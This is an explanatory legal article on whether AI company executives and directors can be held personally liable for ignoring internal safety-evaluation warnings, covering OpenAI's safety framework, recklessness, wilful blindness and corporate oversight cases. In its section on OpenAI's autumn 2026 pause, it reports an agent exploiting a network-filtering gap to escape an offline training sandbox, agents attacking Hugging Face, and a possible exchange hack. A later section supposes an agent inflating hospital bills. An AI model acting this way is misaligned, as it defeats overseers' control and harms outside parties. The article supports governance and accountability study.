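# Liability of AI company leaders who ignore internal safety warnings

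## How safety warnings reach AI company leaders, and the kinds of fault the law recognises

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them, before release and often during training, for abilities that could help someone do serious harm. Executives, and sometimes a board of directors, receive the results and decide whether to release the model, delay it or stop work on it. If a leader disregards a bad result and people are harmed, the company may have to pay compensation or a fine. Whether the leader must also pay personally or go to prison is a separate legal question, and most of the existing answers come from court cases about older industries such as food, medicines and banking.

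AI company leaders could be held liable under either of two kinds of rule. A conscious-disregard standard makes a person liable only if they were aware of a serious risk or duty and chose to ignore it. An oversight-failure standard makes a person liable for failing to set up, monitor or act on a system that should have brought the risk to their attention. Which standard suits AI companies better depends a good deal on how warnings move within them.

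### From the test to the boardroom

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as help make a biological weapon or break into a defended network. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the company's rules for the most severe risks, describes biological tests in which experts write questions covering five stages of creating a threat, from the first idea to the release of the agent. Other tests measure whether the model can use tools directly, for instance to order precursor materials online. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what an attacker who got past the refusals could extract. OpenAI still treats each round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to draw them out.

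A company can decide in advance how to respond to a score by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that it has said will trigger stronger safeguards, a delay or a halt. It publishes the thresholds, and its promises about what it will do at each, in a document called a safety framework. Some US states now require large developers to have one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists among the shared elements a commitment to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the protections are ready.

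OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives a novice (anyone with a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI has committed not to release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches Critical if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent. At that level the safeguards must be in place during development, and OpenAI says it will halt development until it has worked out which safeguards would suffice. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, designates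 Astra as the company's first model to reach Critical, in cybersecurity.

Under OpenAI's written procedure, staff put every covered model through automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. They compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a body of company leaders from several departments. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper inquiry, such as a laboratory study. It also reads a second report, on safeguards, and recommends release, more testing or stronger protection. Its recommendations go to "OpenAI Leadership", who can approve or reject them. A Safety and Security Committee of the board oversees those decisions. In an update for the February 2025 Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) said the committee can delay a release until the company resolves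 the safety concerns.

Nearly every step involves judgement. The advisory group weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so a score above a threshold does not by itself mean that the model has crossed it. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, the company has taken the cautious approach of treating models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it must record why it considers a risk acceptable. But executives can still reject the group's advice. An executive who does so might be using authority that the company's rules give her, while also breaking a promise in those rules if the safeguards were not in fact good enough.

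The route also creates written records. OpenAI commits to documenting the reports that reach the advisory group and the group's reasoning, employees can ask for a summary, and any employee can report a suspected breach. It is harder to tell from outside how well the written procedure matches the organisation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the framework was under revision. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, also covered a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for this work in July. OpenAI disputes that and says the team remains. Whoever is right, the published framework did not show which staff were passing results up that summer.

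### OpenAI's pause in autumn 2026

On 20 September 2026 an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, got onto the public internet during a training run at OpenAI, when it was supposed to be searching an offline copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the agent found a gap in the filtering of the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) explained that the agent used this gap to send queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's safety case for the run, its structured argument from evidence that the run was safe enough, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet.

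OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own defences again. This was its second pause in less than three months. The earlier one followed a July incident in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The new pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November and summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

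While the pause was on, OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company's researchers had voiced security concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, publicly explained that the version "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in finishing its tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the danger of unauthorised behaviour. Of the two decisions, this one more closely matches the route in the framework, because staff objected to a release and OpenAI delayed it.

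The company has since added steps that depend less on persuading its leaders. Models and their safeguards must pass a safety review before they move from research to use by employees, and another before they go to the public. A central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes an earlier rule, from August, under which automated monitors alert internal teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the teams must pause the run at once if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They do not need to persuade the chief executive first. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the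 trial-and-error stage of training. Leaders would then have the assumptions in writing before the run continued, and a court might later want to know what information they had at that point.

The episode should be interpreted cautiously. Most of the account is OpenAI's own, and the incident report may not cover everything. Kahn noted that the research firm Transluce had found signs of a possible attempt by an OpenAI agent to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. The pause was also triggered by an actual escape, which leaders probably find easier to act on than a test score about what a model might help a stranger do. Finally, the incident report, as IANS quoted it, attributes the decision to "we", whereas personal liability requires identifying an individual.

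### Who answers, and in which court

A company is a legal person, separate from the people who own and run it. It is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, and under US federal law it can also be guilty of crimes they commit on its behalf. People injured by a product usually sue the company, which has more money than any of its managers. A leader is not liable merely because the company is, with exceptions for certain positions. Usually, a claimant or prosecutor has to show what the leader personally did, knew or neglected.

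It matters whether a leader is a director or an officer. Directors, the members of the board, meet from time to time, appoint the chief executive and depend heavily on what management chooses to report. Officers, the senior executives, run the company from day to day and can hold back a release immediately. One person may be both, as chief executives often are. At OpenAI, a lawyer looking for the director who should have seen a warning would have to consider more than one board. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, while OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for the European code, and its directors oversee the risks for that purpose. Material changes to the framework go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation.

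In a civil case, a private party or a regulator must show that its version of events is more likely than not to be true, and the usual result is money or a court order. The derivative suit, a civil action in which shareholders sue the company's own leaders on the company's behalf, is particularly relevant here. Any money recovered goes to the company, so a person injured by its AI model gets none of it. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and can ask for prison. Companies commonly insure their leaders against civil claims and pay for their lawyers, but a leader sentenced to prison must serve the sentence personally.

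### The ladder of fault

Lawyers grade blame by state of mind. Most American law students learn the grades from the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and scholars, completed in 1962. Suppose a chief executive releases a model and somebody uses it to make a pathogen. She acted purposely if she wanted that to happen, and knowingly if she was practically certain that it would. She was reckless if she was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it and released the model anyway. She was negligent if she was unaware of such a risk but should have been aware of it. Strict liability ranks below these four grades, because the prosecution need not prove any state of mind about the matter.

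Purpose and knowledge, the two most serious kinds of fault, will rarely fit a product release, because a commercial laboratory does not want an attack and nobody can be practically certain that one will follow. Most of the argument will therefore be about whether a leader was reckless or negligent, which depends entirely on whether the leader was aware of the risk or only should have been.

Criminal negligence, under the Model Penal Code, requires a gross departure from the care that a reasonable person would take, while civil negligence requires only a failure to take reasonable care. A common practice can still fall short of reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case in which a court held that a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of the required standard, although going without one was common, because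 a receiver cost so little compared with the lost cargo. The paper argues that the same reasoning already gives voluntary AI standards some legal force. The reasoning is also relevant to a clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* that lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI announces the change, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. The rival's weaker safeguards might explain OpenAI's decision, but under the reasoning in the tugboat case they would not be a complete defence to a negligence claim.

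In the company law of Delaware, where a large share of big American companies are incorporated, the important term is bad faith, which means knowingly failing to do one's duty to the company and is more serious than carelessness. Delaware allows companies to shield their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large ones do, so a shareholder who wants money from a director generally has to prove a more serious fault, such as bad faith.

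### Two standards in two bodies of law

Conscious disregard and oversight failure each appear in company law and in criminal law, which makes four combinations.

| | Company law | Criminal law |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious disregard | Bad faith: the leader knows of a duty to the company, or sees a red flag, and deliberately does nothing | Recklessness: the leader knowingly takes a substantial and unjustifiable risk; wilful blindness can count as knowledge |
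| Oversight failure | Breach of the duty of oversight: the leader sets up no reporting system, or has one and ignores it | Responsible corporate officer doctrine: the leader had the power to prevent the offence and did not, whether or not she knew of it |

A red flag is a warning that reaches a leader and shows that the company is probably breaking the law or causing serious harm. Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact one already believes is probably true. The responsible corporate officer doctrine is a US rule that covers only certain public-welfare offences, such as selling contaminated food.

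The table's columns separate criminal law, which protects the public from danger, from company law, which protects the company from disloyalty. A leader can be at fault under one but not the other. For example, she might understand that a release endangers strangers but sincerely believe that it is good for the shareholders. The rows are less distinct than they look in the table. Delaware's courts require bad faith even for a failure of oversight, so the test in the lower left cell includes part of the test in the cell above it. Wilful blindness can look like poor oversight because the leader lacks the information, but courts can treat her as having it.

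### One release, four versions

A hypothetical case makes the combinations easier to compare. A laboratory runs four tests of biological risk on a new model, and the model crosses the company's threshold on three of them. The head of safety asks in writing for a six-week delay. The company releases the model two days later. These facts are the same in every version of the case, but the chief executive's relation to the warning differs.

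In variant A she read it and overrode it.

In variant B she read it and preferred the view of another expert, who thought the model safe to release.

In variant C she never saw it, because she had told staff not to send her such results.

In variant D she never saw it either, because no channel existed to bring it to her.

The fourth test matters most in B. Real frameworks call for a judgement on all the evidence, and when the result is split, an honest expert could doubt that the model has crossed the line. So could an expert whom she picked for his conclusion. The files in A and B would look similar, each showing a warning received and a release approved, but the cases differ in what she believed and how she came to believe it.

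In both C and D, the leader has no memo and could truthfully testify that she had not read one. In C, this is the result of her own instruction to staff, which may suggest that she had some idea of what the results would contain. In D, there may be no such instruction. Perhaps the company grew quickly and nobody wrote a procedure for reporting results, or a reorganisation removed the one person who used to pass them to senior management.

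The case ends at the release, before any injury. Some offences and claims require a death or a financial loss, while others require only the release itself or the rule violation behind it. The case also does not specify what the directors heard. In variant A, the chief executive has the written warning in her inbox, but the board could still know nothing. The directors' position would then be more like hers in variant D.

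## Conscious disregard in criminal law: recklessness and wilful blindness

In variant A, where the chief executive saw the warning and overrode it, a prosecutor would probably consider recklessness first. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person is reckless about a result if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that his conduct will produce it. Disregarding the risk must also be a gross deviation from what a law-abiding person would do in his situation, given the purpose of his conduct and the facts he knew. The Code is not binding, but many states have enacted this definition with few changes. Counsel Stack's *Illinois Statutes § 4-6* reproduces one version now in force.

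### The words of the definition

The Code gives no figure for a "substantial" risk. Hawaii adopted the phrase, and according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, nobody can define precisely which risks a person may not ignore. This leaves room for argument when a harm is enormous but unlikely. Suppose the head of safety puts the chance at one in a thousand that releasing the model will lead to an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is ten deaths, and a jury that considered probability and severity together could easily call the risk substantial. The defence would reply that a one-in-a-thousand chance is not substantial. Under the Code, juries must consider the "nature and degree" of the risk, which seems to favour the prosecutor, but a case of this kind would be new. Both sides would also have to separate the risk the release added from the risk that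 already existed. The release added less if attackers could get the same help from a model already on the market.

A risk can be substantial and still justifiable. The Hawaii commentary quotes the Code's chief drafter on a surgeon who performs an operation that will probably kill the patient, because the patient has no safer chance. AI companies would point to medical research, or to the value of finding software flaws before criminals do. But in the hypothetical case, the head of safety asked for only six weeks, so the chief executive has to justify releasing the model now instead of six weeks later. A useful model would still provide most of its benefits after that delay. The company might lose its lead over a competitor, but a jury may not consider that a good reason to endanger strangers.

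The prosecutor must also show that the leader was actually aware of the risk. Confessions are rare, so prosecutors prove awareness from documents and from what colleagues remember telling the defendant. General knowledge that a business is dangerous is weaker evidence. An AI executive may say in public that the technology could kill many people and still never have considered whether a particular model would help somebody make a pathogen. *Opaque Recklessness* (Ferzan, 2001) examines people who knowingly do something risky without thinking through the specific harm. They fall outside the Code's definition, and Ferzan argued that lawmakers who want to punish them must either widen that definition or define a new mental state. A written evaluation report makes it harder for an executive to claim they never considered the harm, because the report names it, although an uncertain score leaves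 some doubt about what the reader understood.

A person disregards a risk by going ahead despite it, even without wanting anyone to get hurt. In *United States v. Blankenship*, Judge Wynn (2017) compared a coal executive to a driver who takes out a car knowing that its brakes do not work. A leader who reads a warning and fixes the problem before release has not disregarded the risk. The case is harder when she adds a safeguard that her own staff consider too weak.

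The jury then has to decide whether her conduct was a gross deviation from that of a law-abiding person in her position. The company's safety framework would be useful evidence. Breaking it is not in itself a crime, but if a chief executive promised not to release a model at a certain level of danger and then released one, her promise is evidence of what she thought a careful company would do. Other companies' decisions matter too. OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Beaumont reported, would make it harder for a leader to argue that commercial pressure rules out waiting.

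### Avoiding the answer

Some offences, such as fraud, require knowledge, so awareness of a risk is not enough. Courts have long refused to let defendants escape liability for these offences by deliberately avoiding the facts. The US Supreme Court gave its fullest account of this rule in a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*.

SEB, a French company, had patented a fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought one in Hong Kong, where SEB sold it without US patent markings, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's. He failed to find the patent and wrote a letter clearing the product. Pentalpha later argued that it had not known of the patent.

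Under Justice Alito's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, a defendant is wilfully blind only if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that test because a known risk may fall well short of a high probability, and because a person can be indifferent without trying to stay ignorant. It still upheld the verdict against Pentalpha, largely because the company had withheld information from its lawyer.

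The Model Penal Code's rule is easier to satisfy than the federal test. It treats a person as knowing a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. It does not require a deliberate step to avoid the truth. A leader who was nearly sure that the results were bad and never asked could count as knowing under a state law modelled on the Code, but perhaps not under the federal test.

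Inexpensive internal search tools may make it harder to distinguish merely not asking from deliberately avoiding knowledge. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) suggests that a company's decision not to run a quick, inexpensive query that would have informed it could support a finding of wilful blindness. This is a proposal about corporate knowledge and does not bind courts. *Global-Tech* still requires deliberate action, and merely not searching is weak evidence of that. But a chief executive who routinely uses an internal assistant to look things up, yet never checks the evaluation results, might have trouble explaining that omission to a jury.

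### Finding an offence

Nobody can be convicted of recklessness alone, because it is a state of mind, so a prosecutor needs an offence that includes it. Under the Model Penal Code, recklessness is enough if a criminal statute does not specify the fault required. But the Code also provides that a person who merely fails to act commits no offence unless the law defining the crime covers omissions or some other law imposes a duty to act. Releasing a model is plainly an act, but leaving it on the market after a bad test, or never creating a reporting system, may be only an omission.

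The most obvious general offence after a death is manslaughter, which the *Model Penal Code* defines as recklessly causing a person's death. Many states call their version involuntary manslaughter, and some accept gross negligence in place of recklessness. If nobody has died, a prosecutor could consider reckless endangerment, which means recklessly doing something that puts, or may put, another person in danger of death or serious injury. The Code makes it a misdemeanour. Both are mainly state offences, since the federal manslaughter statute is largely limited to places under federal jurisdiction, such as federal land and ships at sea. A county prosecutor could therefore end up handling a case about the release of a frontier model.

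Reckless endangerment suits the hypothetical release because a prosecutor can bring the charge before any attack occurs. However, the charge usually covers more immediate dangers, such as firing a gun near a crowd or driving drunk. An evaluation shows what a model can do for someone who wants to cause harm. The prosecutor would also need evidence that such people existed, could get access to the model and could carry out the remaining steps. Otherwise, the defence would argue that the danger was only theoretical.

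In a manslaughter case, the death removes that doubt, but the prosecutor has to prove causation: beyond reasonable doubt, the victim would not have died without the release. This could be very difficult if the attacker used several tools or had a doctorate in microbiology. Records of the attacker's conversations with the model would help, if the company kept them.

The death must also fall within the risk that the leader disregarded. In *Johnson v. State*, an Alaska case from 2010, the state argued that Johnson had recklessly left a baby with a woman who was starving the child. The jury convicted him but also found unanimously that the baby had died of head trauma and that starvation was not a cause. The trial court set aside the verdict and ordered a new trial. The same mismatch could arise if an AI company's chief executive ignored a warning about biological weapons and a user then shut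 down a hospital's computers. Under the Code, the victim need not be the person the defendant had in mind, but the kind of harm must match, and the result must not be too remote or accidental to bear on the defendant's guilt.

The attacker's own choice also makes conviction harder. Criminal courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person responsible for what another freely decided to do, and New Jersey and Hawaii direct courts to ask whether the result depended too much on someone else's voluntary act. Juries sometimes convict despite such an act. In 2024 two Michigan juries convicted Jennifer and James Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter after their fifteen-year-old son killed four students at his school. The parents had bought him the gun, and on the morning of the shooting the school had shown them a violent drawing he had made. An AI executive would be much further from the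 killing. She would probably never have heard of the user, who would be one of millions and might have spent weeks getting round the safeguards. Her best argument would be that she could not have foreseen this particular person. The prosecutor's best reply would be that the evaluation was meant to measure what happens when such a person uses the model.

Causation is easier to prove if the model itself does the damage, for instance by breaking into a network while carrying out an innocent task, because no human wrongdoer intervenes between the release and the harm. But a guilty mind is then harder to prove. Peterson and Nolette (2025), in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, imagine a hospital whose AI agent starts inflating bills to the government without anyone noticing. The hospital's managers might be negligent, but a conviction under the healthcare fraud statute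 requires proof that they acted knowingly and wilfully. In this example, the managers received no warning. If they had read a test report showing that the agent inflated bills under financial pressure, the case against them would be much stronger.

### What prosecutors have actually proved

American prosecutors have brought at least three prominent cases that AI companies might learn from. All three followed deaths, but prosecutors did not charge any defendant with manslaughter or simply with ignoring a warning.

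Stewart Parnell was the president of Peanut Corporation of America, whose factory in Blakely, Georgia, was the source of a national salmonella outbreak. According to the Eleventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Parnell, et al* (2018), Parnell had the company retest contaminated product until it got a negative result, ship product before results arrived, and ship some even after confirmed positives. When he learned that a shipment was waiting for its salmonella results, he replied, "Just ship it," according to KQED's *Peanut Exec Gets 28 Years in Prison for Deadly Salmonella Outbreak*.

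Customers often required a certificate showing that each lot had tested negative. The company attached results from earlier lots to new lots made for Kellogg's. Between January 2008 and January 2009, more than 60% of the lots of peanut paste made for Kellogg's had no microbiological test. Mary Wilkerson, the quality assurance director, wrote to a colleague in June 2008 that one production line had a salmonella problem at least every other week. An investigator from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who already knew of four positive results that year asked Parnell about any others, and he said he knew of none.

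The jury convicted Parnell of conspiracy, fraud, selling misbranded and adulterated food, and obstruction of justice. It found him guilty on 67 of 68 counts, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Peanut Company President Receives Largest Criminal Sentence in Food Safety Case*. Law360's *A More Than Peanuts Sentence of Food Company Officials* (2018) explains that the food-law felonies required an intent to defraud or mislead and carried up to three years in prison for each violation. Prosecutors proved that intent with the false certificates. They agreed not to present evidence of the nine deaths linked to the outbreak, but the jury heard about more than 700 illnesses.

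Judge Sands sentenced Parnell to 336 months (28 years), largely because of the financial losses. The judge attributed $144.5 million in losses to him, and the appeals court noted that losses above $20 million were enough to raise the top of his sentencing range to life. Recklessness came up only at sentencing, when the judge found that Parnell and his brother Michael, who managed the Kellogg's sales, should have known that they were creating a reckless risk of death or serious injury. "Should have known" is a weaker finding than the awareness the Model Penal Code requires. The Eleventh Circuit rejected the brothers' latest challenge in August 2025, and Food Safety News' *Six years of appeals ends with the Parnell brothers still in federal* (2025) gives Stewart Parnell's release date as 2038.

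The retesting is the part most likely to worry an AI company, which may have good scientific reasons to run an evaluation again. The first run may have had a software fault, or testers may have found a better way to draw out the model's abilities. Retesting becomes much more like Parnell's conduct if the company keeps only the passing result and presents it to a customer or regulator as the complete record. If the company releases the model without making any claim about its safety, most of the charges that sent Parnell to prison would not apply. Wilkerson, however, received five years for obstruction because she gave the FDA investigator a single false answer about positive tests.

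The case against Don Blankenship, chairman and chief executive of Massey Energy, more closely resembles a case about ignored warnings. An explosion at the company's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. Inspectors had found 549 violations there in 2009 alone, many of them involving poor ventilation and combustible material, both of which contributed to the explosion. Blankenship received daily reports of the violations. Wynn's opinion also describes testimony that Blankenship told the man in charge of the mine that breaking safety laws and paying the fines was cheaper than obeying them.

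The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* also quotes a written warning in which a senior safety official told Blankenship that the company's attitude showed "a lack of concern for both safety and the law". In a conversation he recorded himself, Blankenship said this document would be terrible to have in discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, if there were a fatal accident. The recording is unusually strong evidence that a leader read a warning and understood it. Bill Ross, Massey's former manager of technical services, testified that he had told Blankenship before the explosion that the company's practices could lead to a fatal accident, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Massey Energy CEO Sentenced to a Year in Federal Prison*.

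Even so, the jury convicted Blankenship only of conspiring to wilfully violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanour. It acquitted him of making false statements and securities fraud, and did not convict him of a more serious form of conspiracy that carried up to five years, as Juneau Empire's *Ex-coal CEO convicted of misdemeanor conspiracy* (2015) reported. The judge gave him the maximum for the misdemeanour, one year in prison and a $250,000 fine. The conviction did not depend on the explosion, which hardly came up at the trial, according to Mother Jones' *Notorious Coal Baron Don Blankenship Sentenced to a Year in Prison* (2016). Prosecutors had to prove that Blankenship conspired to break safety rules, but not that he caused 29 deaths.

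On appeal, Blankenship argued that reckless disregard of the safety rules should not count as wilfully violating them. Wynn and the other two judges disagreed. Coal industry associations had warned that counting recklessness as wilfulness would discourage executives from overseeing safety closely, since an executive who receives daily reports is easier to convict. Wynn answered that a mine operator who deliberately avoids learning about safety problems can also be convicted, so avoiding the reports would not protect him.

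That answer depends on mining law, so it does not apply to every industry. The federal Mine Safety Act gives operators the primary responsibility for preventing unsafe conditions, and the court approved a definition of reckless disregard that covers standards the defendant "should have known". Under the Model Penal Code, a leader who should have known but did not is only negligent. The case is also imperfect authority for convicting a leader on recklessness alone, because the government told the Supreme Court that a separate conspiracy instruction had ensured that the jury found Blankenship knew his conduct was unlawful.

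The mining case also relied on rules that Massey had not written. Inspectors decided what counted as a violation, and Blankenship could not amend the standards. An AI company usually chooses its own capability thresholds. A prosecutor could use a breach of those thresholds as evidence of recklessness, but could charge a leader with conspiring to violate a mandatory safety standard only if a statute had made the threshold mandatory.

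Mark Forkner was Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, not a director or senior executive. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, and investigators linked both to flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Texas' *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud* sets out the accusation that he deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group that evaluated the plane, and so helped Boeing obtain tens of millions of dollars from airlines. The indictment alleged that he learned of an important change to MCAS in November 2016 and withheld this information. Prosecutors said he wanted to spare Boeing the cost of more pilot training.

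Prosecutors brought six counts, but the two about aircraft parts did not reach trial, FlightGlobal reported, leaving four of wire fraud. In March 2022 the jury acquitted Forkner of all four. Koenig, in *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*, reported that the jury deliberated for less than two hours, while Courthouse News reported less than one. The defence said that Boeing's engineers had changed the software without his knowledge and that Boeing and the FAA had made him a scapegoat, according to AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case*. One juror suggested that the real problem was a corporate and regulatory failure of communication, Flying reported. Boeing had settled with the Justice Department for $2.5 billion, but prosecutors charged no employee other than Forkner.

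The jury needed only a reasonable doubt to acquit Forkner, so the verdict does not establish what he knew. The case does show how a large organisation can make fraud hard to prove. Engineers may understand the hazard while someone else deals with the regulator, and a prosecutor must prove that the person who made the false statement knew enough for it to be a lie. AI companies divide work in much the same way, with one team testing the model and another writing the public safety report. If the second team receives only a summary, it may honestly publish something the testers know is wrong.

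### The four versions of the release

Variant A is the strongest case for recklessness. The head of safety's memo is good evidence that the chief executive was aware of the specific danger, and the option of a short delay makes the risk harder to justify. Blankenship's remark about discovery suggests that an investigator would also look for a message showing how the chief executive reacted to the memo. She could still say that she thought the threshold was set too low, or that the existing safeguards were adequate, and the prosecutor would have to disprove it. On these facts, with no injury, the only general offence available is probably reckless endangerment, with all its difficulties. If somebody later used the model to kill, manslaughter would become possible, but the attacker's choice could still defeat the charge. Even the strongest case on state of mind might therefore end in an acquittal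 or never reach court.

In variant B, she read the same warning but accepted another expert's view that the model was safe. The prosecution would probably fail, because under the Code a mistake of fact is a defence if it negates the required state of mind. An honest belief that there was no serious risk therefore defeats recklessness, even if unreasonable. An unreasonable belief could still amount to criminal negligence, which is enough for a few offences.

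But her belief has to be real and cover the whole risk. If the expert persuaded her that an attack was unlikely, she may still have known there was a one-in-twenty chance of it, and a jury could find that risk substantial. The prosecutor would also want to know how she chose the expert and what she told him. Pentalpha's letter from its lawyer did not protect the company, because it had hidden the most important fact from him. A chief executive who sent her expert the one passing test but not the other three would have much the same problem. If the expert saw everything and disagreed in good faith, her defence is strong.

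Variant C, in which she told staff not to send her such results, is mainly a question of wilful blindness. The outcome depends on why she gave the instruction and what she believed when she gave it. Suppose the head of safety told her that the biology results looked terrible, and she replied that she did not want them sent to her. She then believed that there was probably a bad result and acted to avoid seeing it, which satisfies both parts of the *Global-Tech* test. A court could treat her as knowing the memo's contents, and the case would then closely resemble variant A.

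If she gave the instruction a year earlier because she was receiving 400 emails a day, wilful blindness does not apply. She had no belief about this model, which may not have existed yet. In many real cases, the leader would have suspected trouble but been far from sure. That suspicion is too weak for wilful blindness, but it might be enough for recklessness, since releasing a model while aware of a serious chance that it is dangerous can be reckless. The prosecutor would have to prove the suspicion without the memo, probably through testimony from the people she told not to write to her.

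In variant D no channel existed, and she usually escapes liability. She was not aware of the danger, so she did not consciously disregard it, and she took no deliberate step to avoid learning of it. Failing to create a channel is an omission, and the Code allows punishment for that only if some law required her to create one. The result could change under a statute that gives leaders a duty like the mine operator's, or one that allows conviction without proof of knowledge. If somebody dies, she could also face a charge of negligent homicide in some states, but the prosecutor would have to prove causation and show that her failure to notice the risk was a gross departure from reasonable care.

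The directors may be in the same position as the chief executive in variant D even when she is in variant A. If she kept the memo from them and they had no reason to suspect a problem, they are not reckless, even though they had the power to replace her.

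## The duty of oversight in company law, and whether it covers AI evaluation results

Directors who never saw the head of safety's memo are unlikely to be found reckless, but under company law shareholders can still claim that the board failed to arrange to see it. Delaware's courts have developed the most detailed law on this claim, which they treat as a breach of the duty of oversight that leaders owe to the company.

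The duty dates from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had to pay about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the payments. The judge approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but he also wrote that a board must make sure the company has a reporting system "reasonably designed" to give senior managers and the board timely, accurate information about legal compliance and business performance (quoted by the Delaware law firm Morris James, 2023).

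In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court divided the duty of oversight into two branches. Directors are liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any system of reporting or control (the reporting-system branch), or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it, and so kept themselves from learning of problems (the red-flag branch). On either branch, Compliance Week reported, shareholders must show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. The directors of AmSouth, a bank, won the case even though it had paid $50 million in fines and penalties over unreported suspicious transactions. Quimbee's *Stone v. Ritter* explains that the bank already had procedures for reporting such transactions.

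The red-flag branch is therefore a conscious-disregard rule, although lawyers classify it under oversight. To prove criminal recklessness, a prosecutor has to show that the leader was aware of a risk to other people, while a Delaware shareholder has to show that she knew she was neglecting a duty to the company. In Delaware company law, even gross negligence means conduct close to recklessness, and Judge Zurn (2026) of the state's Court of Chancery explained in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* that bad faith is worse than gross negligence.

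The reporting-system branch comes closer to imposing liability for the oversight failure itself. It also requires bad faith, but a court can infer bad faith from the absence of any reporting system, without a document that shows what the directors were thinking.

### Blue Bell, Boeing and McDonald's

Shareholders lost most of these cases until 2019, when the Delaware Supreme Court decided a case about Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker. Blue Bell had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its workforce, according to the court's opinion in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). VanHofwegen's *Marchand v. Barnhill* recounts that managers had received ten listeria reports in the year before the outbreak, but the shareholder who sued found no mention of them in that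 year's board minutes. The shareholder also alleged that the board had no food safety committee, and the court gave weight to this allegation, according to the law firm Willkie (2019).

The court let the claim go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for the company, a phrase that Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) highlights. The directors' ignorance did not help them, because the shareholder was suing over that ignorance. They later settled for $60 million.

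In 2016, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a case against General Motors' directors, according to the legal blog Delaware Litigation. For five years, the company's system for reporting defects had failed to alert them to deadly faults in its ignition switches. But GM did have a reporting system, and setting one up gives directors considerable protection, even if the most important information never reaches them through it.

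Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, received no regular safety reports, and failed to act after the first 737 MAX crash in 2018, writes Meson, a corporate lawyer. In 2021 the judge, Zurn, allowed a shareholder suit against the directors to proceed. She found that most of them faced a substantial likelihood of liability, JD Supra reported. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. The company also agreed to create a board committee on aerospace safety, separate the jobs of chief executive and chair, and have at least three directors with relevant expertise.

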